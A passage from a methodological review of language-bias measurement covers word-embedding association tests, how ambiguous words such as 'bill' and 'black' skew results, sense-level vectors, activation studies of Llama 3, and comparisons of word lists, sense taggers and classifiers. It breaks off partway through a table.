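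These are good reasons to reject explanations invented after the count, but the theory does make a testable prediction. If lower expectations explain the praise, women should do better in adjectives than in ratings on a common scale or in decisions such as promotions. In *Assessment of Gender-Based Linguistic Differences in Physician Trainee Evaluations of Medical Faculty*, trainees used different words for female and male teachers, but the average ratings differed by only 0.02 points. The ratings therefore gave no evidence that trainees had a lower opinion of women than their words suggested. Ratings are an imperfect check, because a "4" for teaching can also mean "4 for a woman". Decisions are better evidence where they exist.

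Researchers can also state a hypothesis in advance, so that the data can contradict it. *Contextualizing gender disparities in online teaching evaluations for professors*, for example, hypothesizes that comments on a professor-rating website show shifting standards.

Claims about readers, such as the one about "articulate", need a different test. Researchers can show people the same sentence under different names and ask how capable the person seems. If the answers don't change with the name, the claim doesn't hold for those readers. Audits of language models already use such swaps. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 14 models rated profiles before and after the names and pronouns changed. A separate test kept the neutral name Alex Wilson and changed only the pronouns. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) had models rate a job candidate on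 100 items and changed only the candidate's sex.

Swapping gender labels can produce results that a general suspicion of bias would not predict. *Is the evaluation of performance gender specific?* describes an experiment by Bohren and colleagues, who posted questions and answers on a mathematics forum from 140 accounts with male or female usernames. Questions posted under female names earned lower scores when the accounts were new, but higher scores when the accounts had a high reputation. Scores for answers did not differ. Sometimes the label isn't the cause at all, as the title *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical and gender is unknown* indicates.

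A swap keeps the words fixed, so it cannot test a claim about which words a model chooses. Testing the claim that models overuse "resilience" for Black women requires new texts and a word chosen beforehand. Lutz and colleagues came close to such a test when they looked for the themes of *Marked Personas* in other companies' models, where the theme of resilience might not have appeared. Readers may still disagree about whether the repetition amounts to a harmful stereotype. Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 users of AI companions, who disagreed about which portrayals were stereotypical. Some disliked overt signs of race but still expected culturally distinctive answers.

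## Ambiguous words in association tests

Researchers can also look for bias without any texts about people, by measuring how closely a language model links words for a group with words such as "career", "pleasant" or "guilty". These association tests usually present words singly or in short lists, so often no sentence shows which sense of an ambiguous word applies.

### Word vectors and the WEAT

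A word vector, or embedding, represents a word as a list of numbers, often a few hundred. A program learns the numbers from a large collection of text and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar surroundings, so "doctor" is close to "surgeon". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

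Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into paired categories, and replaced the reaction times with cosine similarities. The WEAT needs two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as men's and women's names, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as career and family words. Each target word $w$ gets a score for how much closer it is to $A$ than to $B$:

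$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the average scores of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose "john" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the career words and 0.20 to the family words, which gives it a score of 0.10. If "paul" scores 0.06, "amy" −0.06 and "lisa" −0.10, the averages are 0.08 for the men's names and −0.08 for the women's. The effect size is the difference between these averages, 0.16, divided by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.0825, which gives 1.94. With two sets of equal size, the effect size cannot exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if all the words within each set have the same score.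 To see whether chance could explain a result, researchers reshuffle the target words between the two sets and check how often the difference is at least as large.

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) report in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* that the original study found two common kinds of vectors linked career words more closely with men's names than with women's. The vectors also linked pleasant words more closely with European-American names than with African-American ones.

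### "Bill" as a man's name

GloVe and word2vec, two widely used kinds of word vectors, are static, which means that a spelling has the same vector in every sentence. This vector reflects all the word's occurrences, so the vector of a word with several senses is roughly an average of the vectors those senses would have had separately, with more weight on the common ones.

"Bill" can be a man's name, a request for payment or a proposed law. Suppose the name and payment senses occur equally often and have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The name sense has a similarity of 0.6 to "john" and 0.1 to "salary", while the payment sense has similarities of 0 and 0.5. A single vector for "bill" that averages the two has a length of about 0.71. Its similarity to "john" is therefore 0.3/0.71, or about 0.42, and its similarity to "salary" is the same, although the name sense alone is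 much closer to "john".

Researchers have used a list of men's names that includes "Bill". When Huang applied the WEAT to adjectives from GPT-4's teaching evaluations, the men's names were "john", "paul", "mike", "kevin", "steve", "greg", "jeff" and "bill", all in lower case. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) used the same list with several sets of vectors, including the set Huang used, GloVe vectors learned from 840 billion words of web text.

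The effect of the missing capital letter depends on whether the vectors are case-sensitive. A case-insensitive vector for "bill" blends the name with the word's other senses, while a case-sensitive one mostly represents a debt or a law, because "Bill" has its own vector. Huang does not say which kind these vectors are, but people who use them generally describe them as case-sensitive. If they are, the list hardly included the name Bill, and the vectors for the other names came mainly from text where people had not capitalized them. Some of those names are also ambiguous in lower case, since "john" can mean a toilet and "mike" a microphone.

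The effect of an ambiguous word depends on its place in the test. "Bill" is one of eight names, so an error of 0.2 in its similarity to some other word changes the average for the men's names by only 0.025. In Huang's test, the adjectives were the targets and the names were the attributes. An error that brought "bill" closer to every adjective by the same amount would cancel when the test compared the two sets of adjectives. The error matters more when names are the targets and career words are the attributes. Huang's career list includes "salary", "office" and "business", and "bill" in the sense of a debt or a law is probably closer to these words than to "wedding" or "cousins". "Bill" would then make the men's names look more career-related than they are.

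Researchers can check whether ambiguous names affect a result by repeating the test with capital letters and by leaving out each name in turn. Du and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang and others, which found that changing the form of a word, for example by capitalising it, could alter the size of a gender bias score and even its direction. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) converted all their texts to lower case because the word lists they were comparing used capitals differently. This makes the lists comparable, but it removes the distinction between the name "Bill" and the word "bill".

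### Separate vectors for separate senses

One remedy is to give each sense of a word its own vector. Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022) examined two collections of such vectors, LMMS and ARES, in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*. Both collections have a vector for each sense in WordNet. For comparison, they averaged the vectors of all a word's senses to make a single vector for the word.

They also built a dataset of short sentences that pair ambiguous words with pleasant or unpleasant attributes. It has 733 test cases for "black" as a race or a colour, including "Black people are friendly" and "The black dress is ugly". Another 2,304 cover 16 words such as "Japanese", which can refer to a nationality or a language. The remaining 324 cover six words, including "engineer" and "nurse", that can be nouns or verbs. The table gives the main results, starting with effect sizes from the WEAT. The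 rows for the new dataset use a different scale.

| Test | LMMS, word | LMMS, sense | ARES, word | ARES, sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.63 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| Instruments and weapons | 1.42 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.99 |
| Maths and art | 1.52 | 1.83 | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Science and art | 1.38 | 1.66 | 0.92 | 1.44 |
| Physical and mental conditions | 0.42 | 0.64 | −0.12 | −0.77 |
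| "Black" as a race | 5.36 | 4.64 | 5.40 | 5.67 |
| "Black" as a colour | 5.36 | 1.64 | 5.40 | 4.83 |
| Nationality | 7.78 | 7.01 | 6.94 | 5.75 |
| Language | 7.78 | 8.23 | 6.94 | 7.38 |
| Occupation as a noun | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Occupation as a verb | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The new dataset provides the best evidence for separating senses, because Zhou and colleagues assigned its senses by hand. "Black" scored higher as a race than as a colour in both collections, but the gap was much larger in LMMS. Occupations scored higher as nouns than as verbs, which fits the idea that gender stereotypes concern who does a job more than what the job involves. A single vector for each word cannot show either difference, because it gives both senses the same score.

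The results for nationality and language are harder to explain, because words such as "Japanese" scored higher as languages than as nationalities. One stereotype in the dataset is that the Japanese language is difficult to understand. A struggling learner could say that without prejudice against Japanese people, so a high score for a language is not clearly a sign of social bias.

In LMMS, both tested senses of "black" scored lower than the word as a whole, although one might expect the word's score to fall between them. The word's vector was an average of all its senses, including the one in "black coffee", and gave rare senses as much weight as common ones. LMMS word vectors are therefore a poor substitute for GloVe vectors, in which common senses dominate.

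Zhou and colleagues conclude that bias can be present in a sense even when it is absent from the word. This can happen when one sense leans towards men and another leans equally towards women, because their average may show no bias. But their table contains few examples, because most of the word vectors already had clear effects. The closest example is the comparison of physical and mental conditions in ARES, where the effect size went from −0.12 for the word vectors to −0.77 for the sense vectors. In a separate test, based on a network of words that people associate with one another, the sense vectors showed less gender bias than the word vectors (0.41 against 0.53 in LMMS and 0.31 against 0.46 in ARES).

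### Taking the closest pair of senses

The sense scores in the WEAT rows also depend on a questionable rule. Zhou and colleagues compared two words by taking the highest similarity between any sense of one and any sense of the other. They assumed that each word shows which sense of the other is meant, as "bill" suggests a payment next to "salary" and a man next to "john".

The maximum rule is reasonable for measuring how related two words seem to a reader, but it is wrong for a test of men's names, where "bill" should be treated as a name whatever the other word is. In the earlier example, the similarity to "salary" was 0.1 for the name and 0.42 for the blended vector. The maximum rule would give 0.5, which is even further from the correct value of 0.1.

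Using the highest similarity between any two senses also favours words with many senses, because the highest of many numbers tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Suppose the similarities between unrelated senses vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Comparing a target word that has two senses with an unpleasant word that has one gives two similarities, and the higher averages 0.06. Comparing the same target word with a pleasant word that has six senses gives 12 similarities, and the highest averages 0.16. The target word would seem closer to the pleasant word only because the pleasant word has more senses. Much of this error cancels if the words in both target sets have similar numbers of senses, which is easy to check.

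Three of the sense-level effect sizes in the table are 2.00 and a fourth is 1.99. The formula gives values this high only if all the flowers have almost exactly the same score as one another, and all the insects do too. This is hard to believe of real words, so it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from the increase from 1.63 to 2.00.

Sense vectors would not have resolved the ambiguity of "bill", because LMMS and ARES do not cover the personal names in the WEAT. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to leave out the tests that compared men with women, European Americans with African Americans, and young people with old people.

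### Vectors that depend on the sentence

Newer language models compute contextual vectors, which differ from sentence to sentence. In BERT, an influential model from Google, "black" has one vector in "black people" and another in "black dress". Zhou and colleagues compared BERT with SenseBERT, a version that other researchers had trained further to predict broad categories of WordNet senses. For each pair of sentences, such as "She is a clumsy engineer" and "He is a clumsy engineer", they checked which one the model made more probable. The score is

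$$100 \times \frac{\text{pairs in which the stereotypical sentence is more probable}}{\text{all pairs}} - 50$$

A score of 0 means no overall preference, and a negative score means that the model favoured the sentences that contradict the stereotype.

| Category | BERT, base | SenseBERT, base | BERT, large | SenseBERT, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.19 | 14.81 | −17.59 | 0.00 |
| Colour | −6.64 | −2.96 | −8.88 | 9.84 |
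| Nationality | 5.79 | 15.34 | 4.28 | 8.10 |
| Language | −0.17 | −2.95 | 6.25 | −3.82 |
| Noun | 10.42 | 14.06 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| Verb | 12.89 | −3.74 | 0.22 | −15.44 |

Zhou and colleagues point out that SenseBERT's score was at least as far from 0 as BERT's in eight of the 12 comparisons. One of the eight is a tie, which leaves seven against four, and a fair coin tossed 11 times would split at least that unevenly more than half the time. The clearest preference found only in SenseBERT is in the verb category for the large models, where BERT scored 0.22 and SenseBERT −15.44, but it runs against the stereotype. For race, the large BERT had a strong preference and SenseBERT had none.

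BERT already takes the sentence into account, so the table does not really compare words with senses. The smaller version's scores for race and colour differ by almost 17 points, although nobody trained it to tell WordNet's senses apart. In the verb category, some sentences are about nursing a baby, and a preference for "she" in these may partly reflect biology rather than bias.

Testing contextual vectors requires choosing sentences that contain each word. Some researchers insert each word into a bland template such as "This is …", which does little to indicate the word's sense. In 2021, Guo and Caliskan proposed a test that uses many real sentences instead. It calculates the effect size repeatedly with different sentences and combines the results into a distribution. *Mind Your Bias* (2022), a critical review that repeated the test, drew 10,000 Reddit sentences for each word.

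A wide spread shows that the result depends on the context, which researchers could not tell from a single number. But randomly chosen sentences with "bill" will include many about electricity bills, and averaging over all of them blends the senses much as a static vector does. To avoid this, researchers would have to sort the sentences by sense before calculating anything.

*Mind Your Bias* mostly obtained the same results as Guo and Caliskan, but the measured bias changed direction in two tests that compared White men with Black women in the older model GPT-2. The review attributes this to keeping whole phrases such as "fried chicken", which Guo and Caliskan had shortened to "chicken". The stereotype is about the dish, so the shorter word does not test the same association.

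### Which words stand for a group

Ambiguity is one of several ways the choice of words can decide a test's result. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 sets of seed words, the words that stand for a group or an idea in such tests, from 18 papers. Seven of the papers had reused sets from earlier work. They also measured how close different sets of words for women were to unpleasant words in two collections of book reviews, one for romance novels and one for history and biography. Some sets showed a clear difference between the two collections, while others showed none.

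Some of the word sets were unlikely to work as measures of bias. A set of names for Black people and a set for White people, both drawn from earlier research, shared the surnames Harris and Robinson. A set of "unpleasant" words included "cancer", which Antoniak and Mimno warn may appear more often with certain demographic groups in some collections of text.

Du and colleagues found that gender bias scores were mostly stable when they retrained the word vectors from a different random starting point. But three common ways of calculating a score from the same vectors often gave conflicting results for individual words. A stable score can also be wrong because of an ambiguous word such as "Bill", which also means an invoice and so would be a poor choice of male name each time the vectors were retrained.

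### "Black" and "white" in prompts

Companies often keep the internal vectors of their chatbots secret, so researchers now run association tests through prompts. Bai and colleagues designed the most common version, which gives a model a list of words and asks it to write one of two group words next to each. An earlier test, from 2019, used "black" and "white" in place of names for racial groups because they are more common words. Both words can also mean colours, and a list without context does not rule out that reading.

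In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested the words "black" and "white" in Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta. They wrote 9,232 prompts. A typical one lists "walkman" and "grenade" and asks the model to assign "white" to one and "black" to the other. Other prompts use negative and positive adjectives, or words for guilt and innocence. Since the model has to use each colour word once, random answers would pair "black" with the negative word half the time.

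The 70-billion-parameter base model, which had learned only to continue text, did so 64.1 per cent of the time. The aligned version, which Meta had trained further to be helpful and avoid harm, did so 91.4 per cent of the time. But when the prompts asked directly whether the models agreed with such associations, the base model gave biased answers 49.6 per cent of the time and the aligned model 8.1 per cent.

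Two changes to the prompts suggest that the aligned model was treating "black" and "white" as colours. Adding the instruction to consider them "purely as colors" hardly changed its result, which was 93.6 per cent. Replacing them with names such as DeShawn and Jake reduced it to 38.5 per cent. That is less than random pairing would give, so the model either leaned in the opposite direction or gave some answers that counted for neither side. (The list of White names includes Bill, but with a capital letter and another man's name beside it, there is little risk that a model would treat him as an invoice.)

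### Evidence from inside the model

Sun and colleagues then examined the activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each word. They gave the smaller 8-billion-parameter model a question about whether "something" refers to race or colour. While the model processed the question, they replaced its activations for "something" with those for "black" or "white" from an association prompt. If the model had represented the word as a colour, the answer "color" should become more probable. Their measure is

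$$r = \Delta P_{\text{colour}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

where each $\Delta P$ is the change in the probability of that answer. A positive $r$ indicates a colour and a negative one indicates a race.

For the aligned model, $r$ was 0.188 with the ordinary association prompts and 0.189 with prompts that specified colours. With prompts that used names, it was −0.345, so the model could represent race when the prompt made it clear. For the base model, $r$ was −0.022 with the ordinary prompts, which means it favoured neither reading. A second method, in which a model describes its own activations in words, gave similar results for the 70-billion-parameter models. The aligned model produced 74 per cent fewer race-related descriptions than the base model.

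The researchers next tried to restore the racial meaning of the words in the small aligned model, which initially paired "black" with the negative word 97.3 per cent of the time. They took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model answered the association prompts. This reduced the figure to 71.2 per cent. Inserting the activations worked best in the early layers and had almost no effect after layer 18 of 32. Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment teaches a model to avoid racist answers, but that this training has no effect when the model does not represent race.

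The result of inserting activations is good evidence that the reading matters, but at 71.2 per cent, most of the tendency above 50 per cent remained. Either the rest has some other source or the method restored the racial reading only partly. Further training on 431 examples had a larger effect, reducing the figure to 42.4 per cent, but this result is weaker evidence about ambiguity because the answers in those examples did more than establish that "black" referred to people. One of them states that Black and White employees often experience workplace ethics policies differently because of unequal enforcement. A model trained on such answers may learn to be cautious about racism as well as to recognise the racial sense.

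The small model gave biased answers to 61.1 per cent of the direct questions, compared with 8.1 per cent for the large model. Because the small model did not consistently avoid racism when race was obvious, the explanation may fit the two models differently.

### Can a colour association be racial bias?

If the aligned model represents "black" as a colour, pairing it with "tragic" or "grenade" may only reproduce the colour's familiar associations. English speakers connect black with mourning and white with innocence, and many weapons are black. The results for names support this interpretation, because a strong prejudice against Black people should also have affected the results for the name "DeShawn".

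Sun and colleagues argue that the association is still biased, because they count an answer as biased whenever a reader could plausibly understand it as racial, even if the speaker claims to have meant something harmless. A user who sees "black" next to "guilty" cannot inspect the activations. The colour reading also fits some of the words badly, since a colour cannot be a "felon" or an "offender". Yet before the intervention, the small model paired "black" with guilt in every prompt.

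Whether it matters that a model may read "black" as a colour depends on what the study is meant to measure. The colour reading does not make the result irrelevant to a study of what the model's output may convey to readers. If the study is about how the model would treat Black people, the prompts with names are more direct evidence, and they did not show the expected bias. A score of 91.4 per cent on word lists is therefore weak evidence that the model would rank a job application from DeShawn below one from Jake.

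Researchers could test how much of the result comes from colour by replacing "black" and "white" with another dark and light pair, such as "navy" and "cream". If the model paired the grenades with "navy" almost as often as with "black", colour would explain most of the pattern. A large difference would suggest that the racial sense contributes even when the activations mainly indicate a colour.

### Reasoning and neutral words in bad company

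Many current models produce intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested whether this changes the results of Bai and colleagues' word association test. They used 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and ran each test 50 times. The score is the share of words the model paired stereotypically in one attribute category, plus the same share in the other category, minus 1. For example, a model that assigns three of seven career words to the man and five of seven family words to the woman scores 3/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.14.

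Across all 15 stereotypes, reasoning reduced the average from 0.589 to 0.181 in Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's average was also lower with reasoning, at 0.130 for o3 compared with 0.413 for GPT-4.1, but this comparison is less direct because these are different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 showed no significant change. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but an audit should still report whether reasoning was switched on, because it can affect the scores.

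Reasoning had the least effect on the stereotypes about skin tone and weight. Apsel and Jones suggest that this may be because words such as "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" have common uses that have nothing to do with people, some of them positive or negative. For example, "dark" is negative in "a dark mood", which has nothing to do with skin. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and two topics out of 15 are limited evidence. They also remark that "Black" and "White" have few other interpretations when paired with words for guilt, and reasoning had its largest effect on that pairing. However, Sun and colleagues found that Llama 3 often treated the words as colours even in such lists, so the context may clarify the meaning for one model and not for another.

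A second experiment concerned words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear near positive or negative words, a property linguists call semantic prosody. People mostly "cause" damage, chaos or illness, and "restore" peace or health. A model that has learned from these uses may link "cause" with unpleasant things even when the word isn't ambiguous, since it can have the same sense in "cause an accident" and "cause a celebration".

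Apsel and Jones used four words that usually appear with positive words ("provide", "gain", "guarantee" and "restore") and four that usually appear with negative ones ("cause", "commit", "peddle" and "ease"). The models' ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly, although with only four words in each, the comparison could have missed a fairly large difference. In the association test, the models tended to pair the first group with positive words and the second with negative words, and reasoning did not significantly change this.

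Reasoning therefore did not weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones think it may bring out values that developers had trained into the models, and developers don't train models to treat the verb "cause" fairly. In an audit, a word could count against the person it describes because of the words it usually appears with. For example, "commit" is on the negative list because people commit crimes, but it is positive in a sentence about a teacher who commits to helping her students.

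### Words a model may not know

A model can also produce an association without knowing what a word means. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. Straattaal ("street language") is a way of speaking that mixes Dutch with words from Surinamese, Moroccan and other languages. The researchers gave models a list of 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents, such as *doekoe* and *geld* (both "money"). The models had to assign each word to one of two names, for example Ayoub, which suggests a migration background, or Dennis, which does not.

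Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every answer followed the stereotype. Qwen3-30B scored lowest of the seven models, at 0.05. But in an earlier check with 228 Straattaal words, even GPT-5.1 had defined only 36 per cent correctly. A model might assign an unfamiliar word to Ayoub merely because the word does not look Dutch.

Oldenhof and colleagues chose the 75 words that the models had most often paraphrased correctly. They then repeated the analysis, including for each model only the Straattaal words it had paraphrased correctly. The bias fell by about 0.08 but did not disappear, so unfamiliar words explained only a small part of it.

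Other association tests could easily copy this check, but it wouldn't show which sense of a word affected the answer. A model that can define "black" as both a race and a colour would pass, whichever sense affected its answer. For ambiguous words, researchers would need to ask about the sense in the same prompt or examine the activations, as Sun and colleagues did. Oldenhof and colleagues avoided this problem in the part of their study with human participants by excluding words with several meanings.

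Making the categories explicit had opposite effects in the two studies. Llama 3 showed less bias when names clearly indicated race, whereas telling the models which words were Straattaal and which names suggested a migration background increased their scores by 0.36. This may be because developers train models to avoid linking Black people with crime, but not migrants with street language. Many people would also regard the second link as knowledge about who uses street language, since researchers have documented it among Dutch speakers.

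Oldenhof and colleagues also gave a version of the prompt test to 40 Dutch speakers. Their average score was 0.84. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, they assigned every Straattaal word to the name associated with a migration background and every standard word to the other name. Such uniform answers suggest that the participants noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately. The researchers therefore describe the test as indirect and doubt that it measures automatic, or "implicit", attitudes.

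## Automatic methods that take the sentence into account

Association tests often present a word on its own, but in letters and evaluations a program can use the surrounding words to work out what "admirable" or "available" conveys there. Some methods make a small correction to a word count, while others ask a language model to assess the whole text.

Suppose a researcher wants to count descriptions of a mathematics teacher as supportive, using a word list that contains both adjectives. Of the four invented sentences below, only the third should count, because the first is a complaint, the second is about slides and the fourth praises her ability. The table shows which sentences a program would count with no correction and with each of three corrections on its own.

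| Sentence | No correction | Only words about a person | No negated words | Only relevant senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She was never available after class." | Counted | Counted | Left out | Counted |
| "Her slides were available online." | Counted | Left out | Counted | Left out |
| "Her patience was admirable." | Counted | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| "Her proofs were admirable." | Counted | Left out | Counted | Counted |

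None of the columns has the right pattern, and a program that combined all three corrections would count nothing.

### Adjectives that describe the person

A parser is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, including which noun an adjective describes. Cryan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypes*, used one to search Wikipedia for adjectives that describe people. They accepted an adjective only if it stood directly before a word for a person, as in "a handsome man", or if a verb such as "be" linked the two, as in "he is handsome".

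This filter correctly removes two of the four sentences, the ones about the slides and the proofs. It also removes "Her patience was admirable", because the adjective describes her patience. That leaves only "She was never available after class", for a total of 1. The total is correct, but the filter should have counted the sentence about her patience instead.

A looser filter could also accept nouns that follow "her" or "his". It would then include the sentence about patience, but also the ones about slides and proofs, because all three have the same grammar. To separate them, the researcher needs a second list that sorts nouns into qualities of care ("patience", "kindness"), signs of ability ("proofs", "expertise") and everything else. People can still inspect such a list, but it takes much more work to compile.

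In Huang's study of teaching evaluations, a strict filter would have removed distracting words such as "online", but also every use of "admirable" printed in the study, because they all describe things like commitment or a teaching style. It might also have treated the two teachers differently. "Always available" describes John Woods directly, while Mary Woods "makes herself available", which fits neither of the two patterns neatly. If GPT-4 used the second phrase mainly for women, the filter would undercount descriptions of women as approachable.

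### Negated words

A simple negation rule checks for "not", "never" or "no" in the few words before a listed word. A more careful rule uses the parser to find which word the negation applies to. Either rule would detect the negation in "never available".

The researcher must then decide how to count negated words. Suppose evaluations of women contain "available" 14 times, four of them negated, and evaluations of men contain it six times, never negated. A plain count gives 14 to 6. If negated words count as 0, the result is 10 to 6, and if they count as −1, it is 6 to 6. Using −1 makes sense for measuring how favourable the texts are, but it hides that the texts about women mention availability more than twice as often.

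Simple rules also make mistakes. "She was hardly ever available" contains none of the three negative words, and "she was not only available but eager to help" is praise even though it contains "not". These mistakes probably matter little in reference letters, because letters written to praise someone contain few negated compliments. Negation matters more in texts that include criticism, such as performance reviews.

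### Identifying the sense of a word

The easiest way to separate senses is to label parts of speech. Cryan and colleagues scored verbs and adjectives separately, and found that "yield" was masculine as a verb and feminine as an adjective. These labels can't separate the two main senses of "available", because both are adjectives. That requires word sense disambiguation, in which a program chooses among the numbered senses in a dictionary.

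Language models have become very good at identifying which sense of a word is meant in a sentence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on 4,861 words in context. For each word, the model received the sentence and a list of WordNet senses and had to pick the right sense. GPT-5.5 did best, with 95.6 per cent correct. When the researchers merged WordNet's fine distinctions into broader concepts, the best models reached 98.7 per cent.

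Always choosing each adjective's most frequent sense was right 61.6 per cent of the time. Like a word list, this rule gives every occurrence of an adjective the same sense, so the gap between 61.6 and 95.6 per cent roughly shows how much information about senses is lost by using a list.

Progress since 2025 is large but hard to measure exactly, because the answer key has changed. In a 2025 study cited by Philippov and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 82.5 per cent and a human expert 91.25 per cent on a sample of 400 words. Philippov and colleagues later had three lexicographers review 363 suspicious answers in the key, then corrected 211 and removed 56. They had chosen those items because versions of GPT-5.5 gave different answers from the old key, which could favour GPT-5.5. That model scored 91.8 per cent under the old key and gained 3.8 points from the corrections. But Claude Fable 5, which came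 out after the items were chosen, gained 3.3 points, so the new key does not seem to favour only GPT-5.5.

All three lexicographers chose the same sense for just 35.5 per cent of the reviewed items. Many of their disagreements would not affect a bias study. For example, they disagreed on whether "fundamental" in "fundamental insights" meant basic or far-reaching, but both senses compliment whoever had the insights. With broader concepts, all three agreed on 63.1 per cent. "Available" has broadly different meanings when it describes a teacher with free time and slides on a website, so the higher accuracy figures are probably the better guide for that word.

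Cost is no longer much of an obstacle either. At the prices in the study, labelling 10,000 adjectives would cost about $107 with GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, or about 35 cents with Gemma 4 31B, an open model that was 92.4 per cent accurate.

Sense tagging removes "Her slides were available online" from the four sentences. It still cannot distinguish admirable patience from admirable proofs, and it keeps the complaint because "available" has the relevant sense there.

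### Rare senses and missing definitions

A tagger with high average accuracy can still distort a comparison if it does badly on rare senses. *Inspicio* (2026) and *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), which both summarise the research, mention that language models still have trouble with rare senses.

In the earlier example, "warm" occurs 20 times in letters about women and 20 times in letters about men, but it describes the person in 18 of the uses about women and 6 of those about men. Suppose a tagger recognises every use that describes a person but mistakes half of the other uses for the same sense. It would count 18 + 1 = 19 for women and 6 + 7 = 13 for men. The ratio would be about 1.5, which is better than the plain count's ratio of 1 but only half the true ratio of 3. A tagger that favours a word's most common sense therefore partly reintroduces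 the plain count's error.

Philippov and colleagues found this tendency in three older systems and traced it to their human-labelled training text. After GPT-5.5 relabelled that text, the systems improved by 11.7 to 17.6 points on words used in a sense other than the first one listed, but lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on the other words.

Models also do worse without a list of the senses to distinguish. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, asked six open models whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, a task where guessing is right about 50 per cent of the time. With broad senses, a list raised average accuracy from 74.9 to 81.0 per cent; with fine senses, it raised it from 67.7 to 71.9 per cent. The models often drew distinctions that the human labellers had not. One model, for example, treated a social club and a decision-making body called a club as different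 meanings.

Asking the models to explain before answering helped with broad senses but not with fine ones, perhaps because it drew attention to small differences between the sentences. These models are small or old by current standards, and the definitions gave them extra information as well as a criterion to apply. Still, a researcher who asks a model to sort uses of "available" would be wise to define the categories.

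### A list and a classifier compared in 2020

A sentence classifier labels a whole passage rather than individual words. Researchers train it on examples that people have labelled, and it learns which combinations of words go with which label. In an early study, Cryan and colleagues compared this approach with a word list for detecting gender stereotypes.

The word list was unusually thorough, with 10,602 words. Crowd workers rated about 2,000 common verbs and adjectives by how strongly they associated each with a typical man or a typical woman, and a statistical model estimated scores for the rest. To score an article, the program added up the scores of its verbs and adjectives.

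For the classifier, 1,090 participants searched the internet for articles about men and women that fitted or contradicted common gender stereotypes. The researchers used most of the 4,333 usable articles to train BERT and kept about a tenth for the final test. The two kinds of article were about equally common, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

| Method | Articles about men | Articles about women |
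|---|---|---|
| List, rated words only | 58% | 62% |
| List, all words | 67% | 68% |
| Classifier | 77% | 80% |

The classifier had the advantage of learning from the same kind of articles it was tested on, while the list's values came from ratings of single words. However, about 150 articles were enough for it to beat the list. It also did better on job advertisements, although it had not been trained on them. Its scores correlated at 0.77 with readers' estimates of how many women held the job, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for two commercial tools based on word lists.

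In the most useful part of the study, Cryan and colleagues read all 141 articles that the list had mislabelled and assigned a likely reason to each mistake.

| Likely reason | Errors |
|---|---|
| The stereotype was subtle or the article lacked the necessary information | 50 |
| The participant had supplied an unsuitable article | 30 |
| The person fitted some stereotypes and contradicted others | 27 |
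| A phrase carried the stereotype, not a single word | 10 |
| The article described several people | 10 |
| The relevant word was not on the list | 8 |
| The word described something other than a person | 6 |

None of the error categories is specifically for words with several senses. The last category comes closest. It accounts for about 4 per cent of the errors and includes phrases such as "tiny shadows", where "tiny" counted as feminine although it described shadows. The parser could have prevented these errors, but the researchers had used it only to build the list, not to score the articles.

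The small number suggests that, for whole articles, double meanings can matter less than a list's inability to weigh conflicting descriptions or tell people apart. It does not prove that ambiguity is harmless, because the researchers had removed words that depended strongly on context, such as "final", before collecting ratings, and they looked for one main reason per error. The classifier was much better at weighing descriptions and telling people apart. Leaving aside the subtle cases and the unsuitable articles, it made a mistake on only seven of the 61 articles that the list got wrong.

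### LABE and the list that labelled everything communal

*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) seems to make the case against word lists even stronger. It introduced the Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE), a test that uses 5,400 prompts to obtain biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters about people of different genders and races. A classifier then labels each sentence as agentic or communal.

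To train the classifier, Wan and Chang assembled 3,724 labelled sentences and set aside 373 for testing. They compared several methods on the test sentences:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Matching words from agentic and communal lists | 46.65% |
| Ready-made sentiment classifier | 52.28% |
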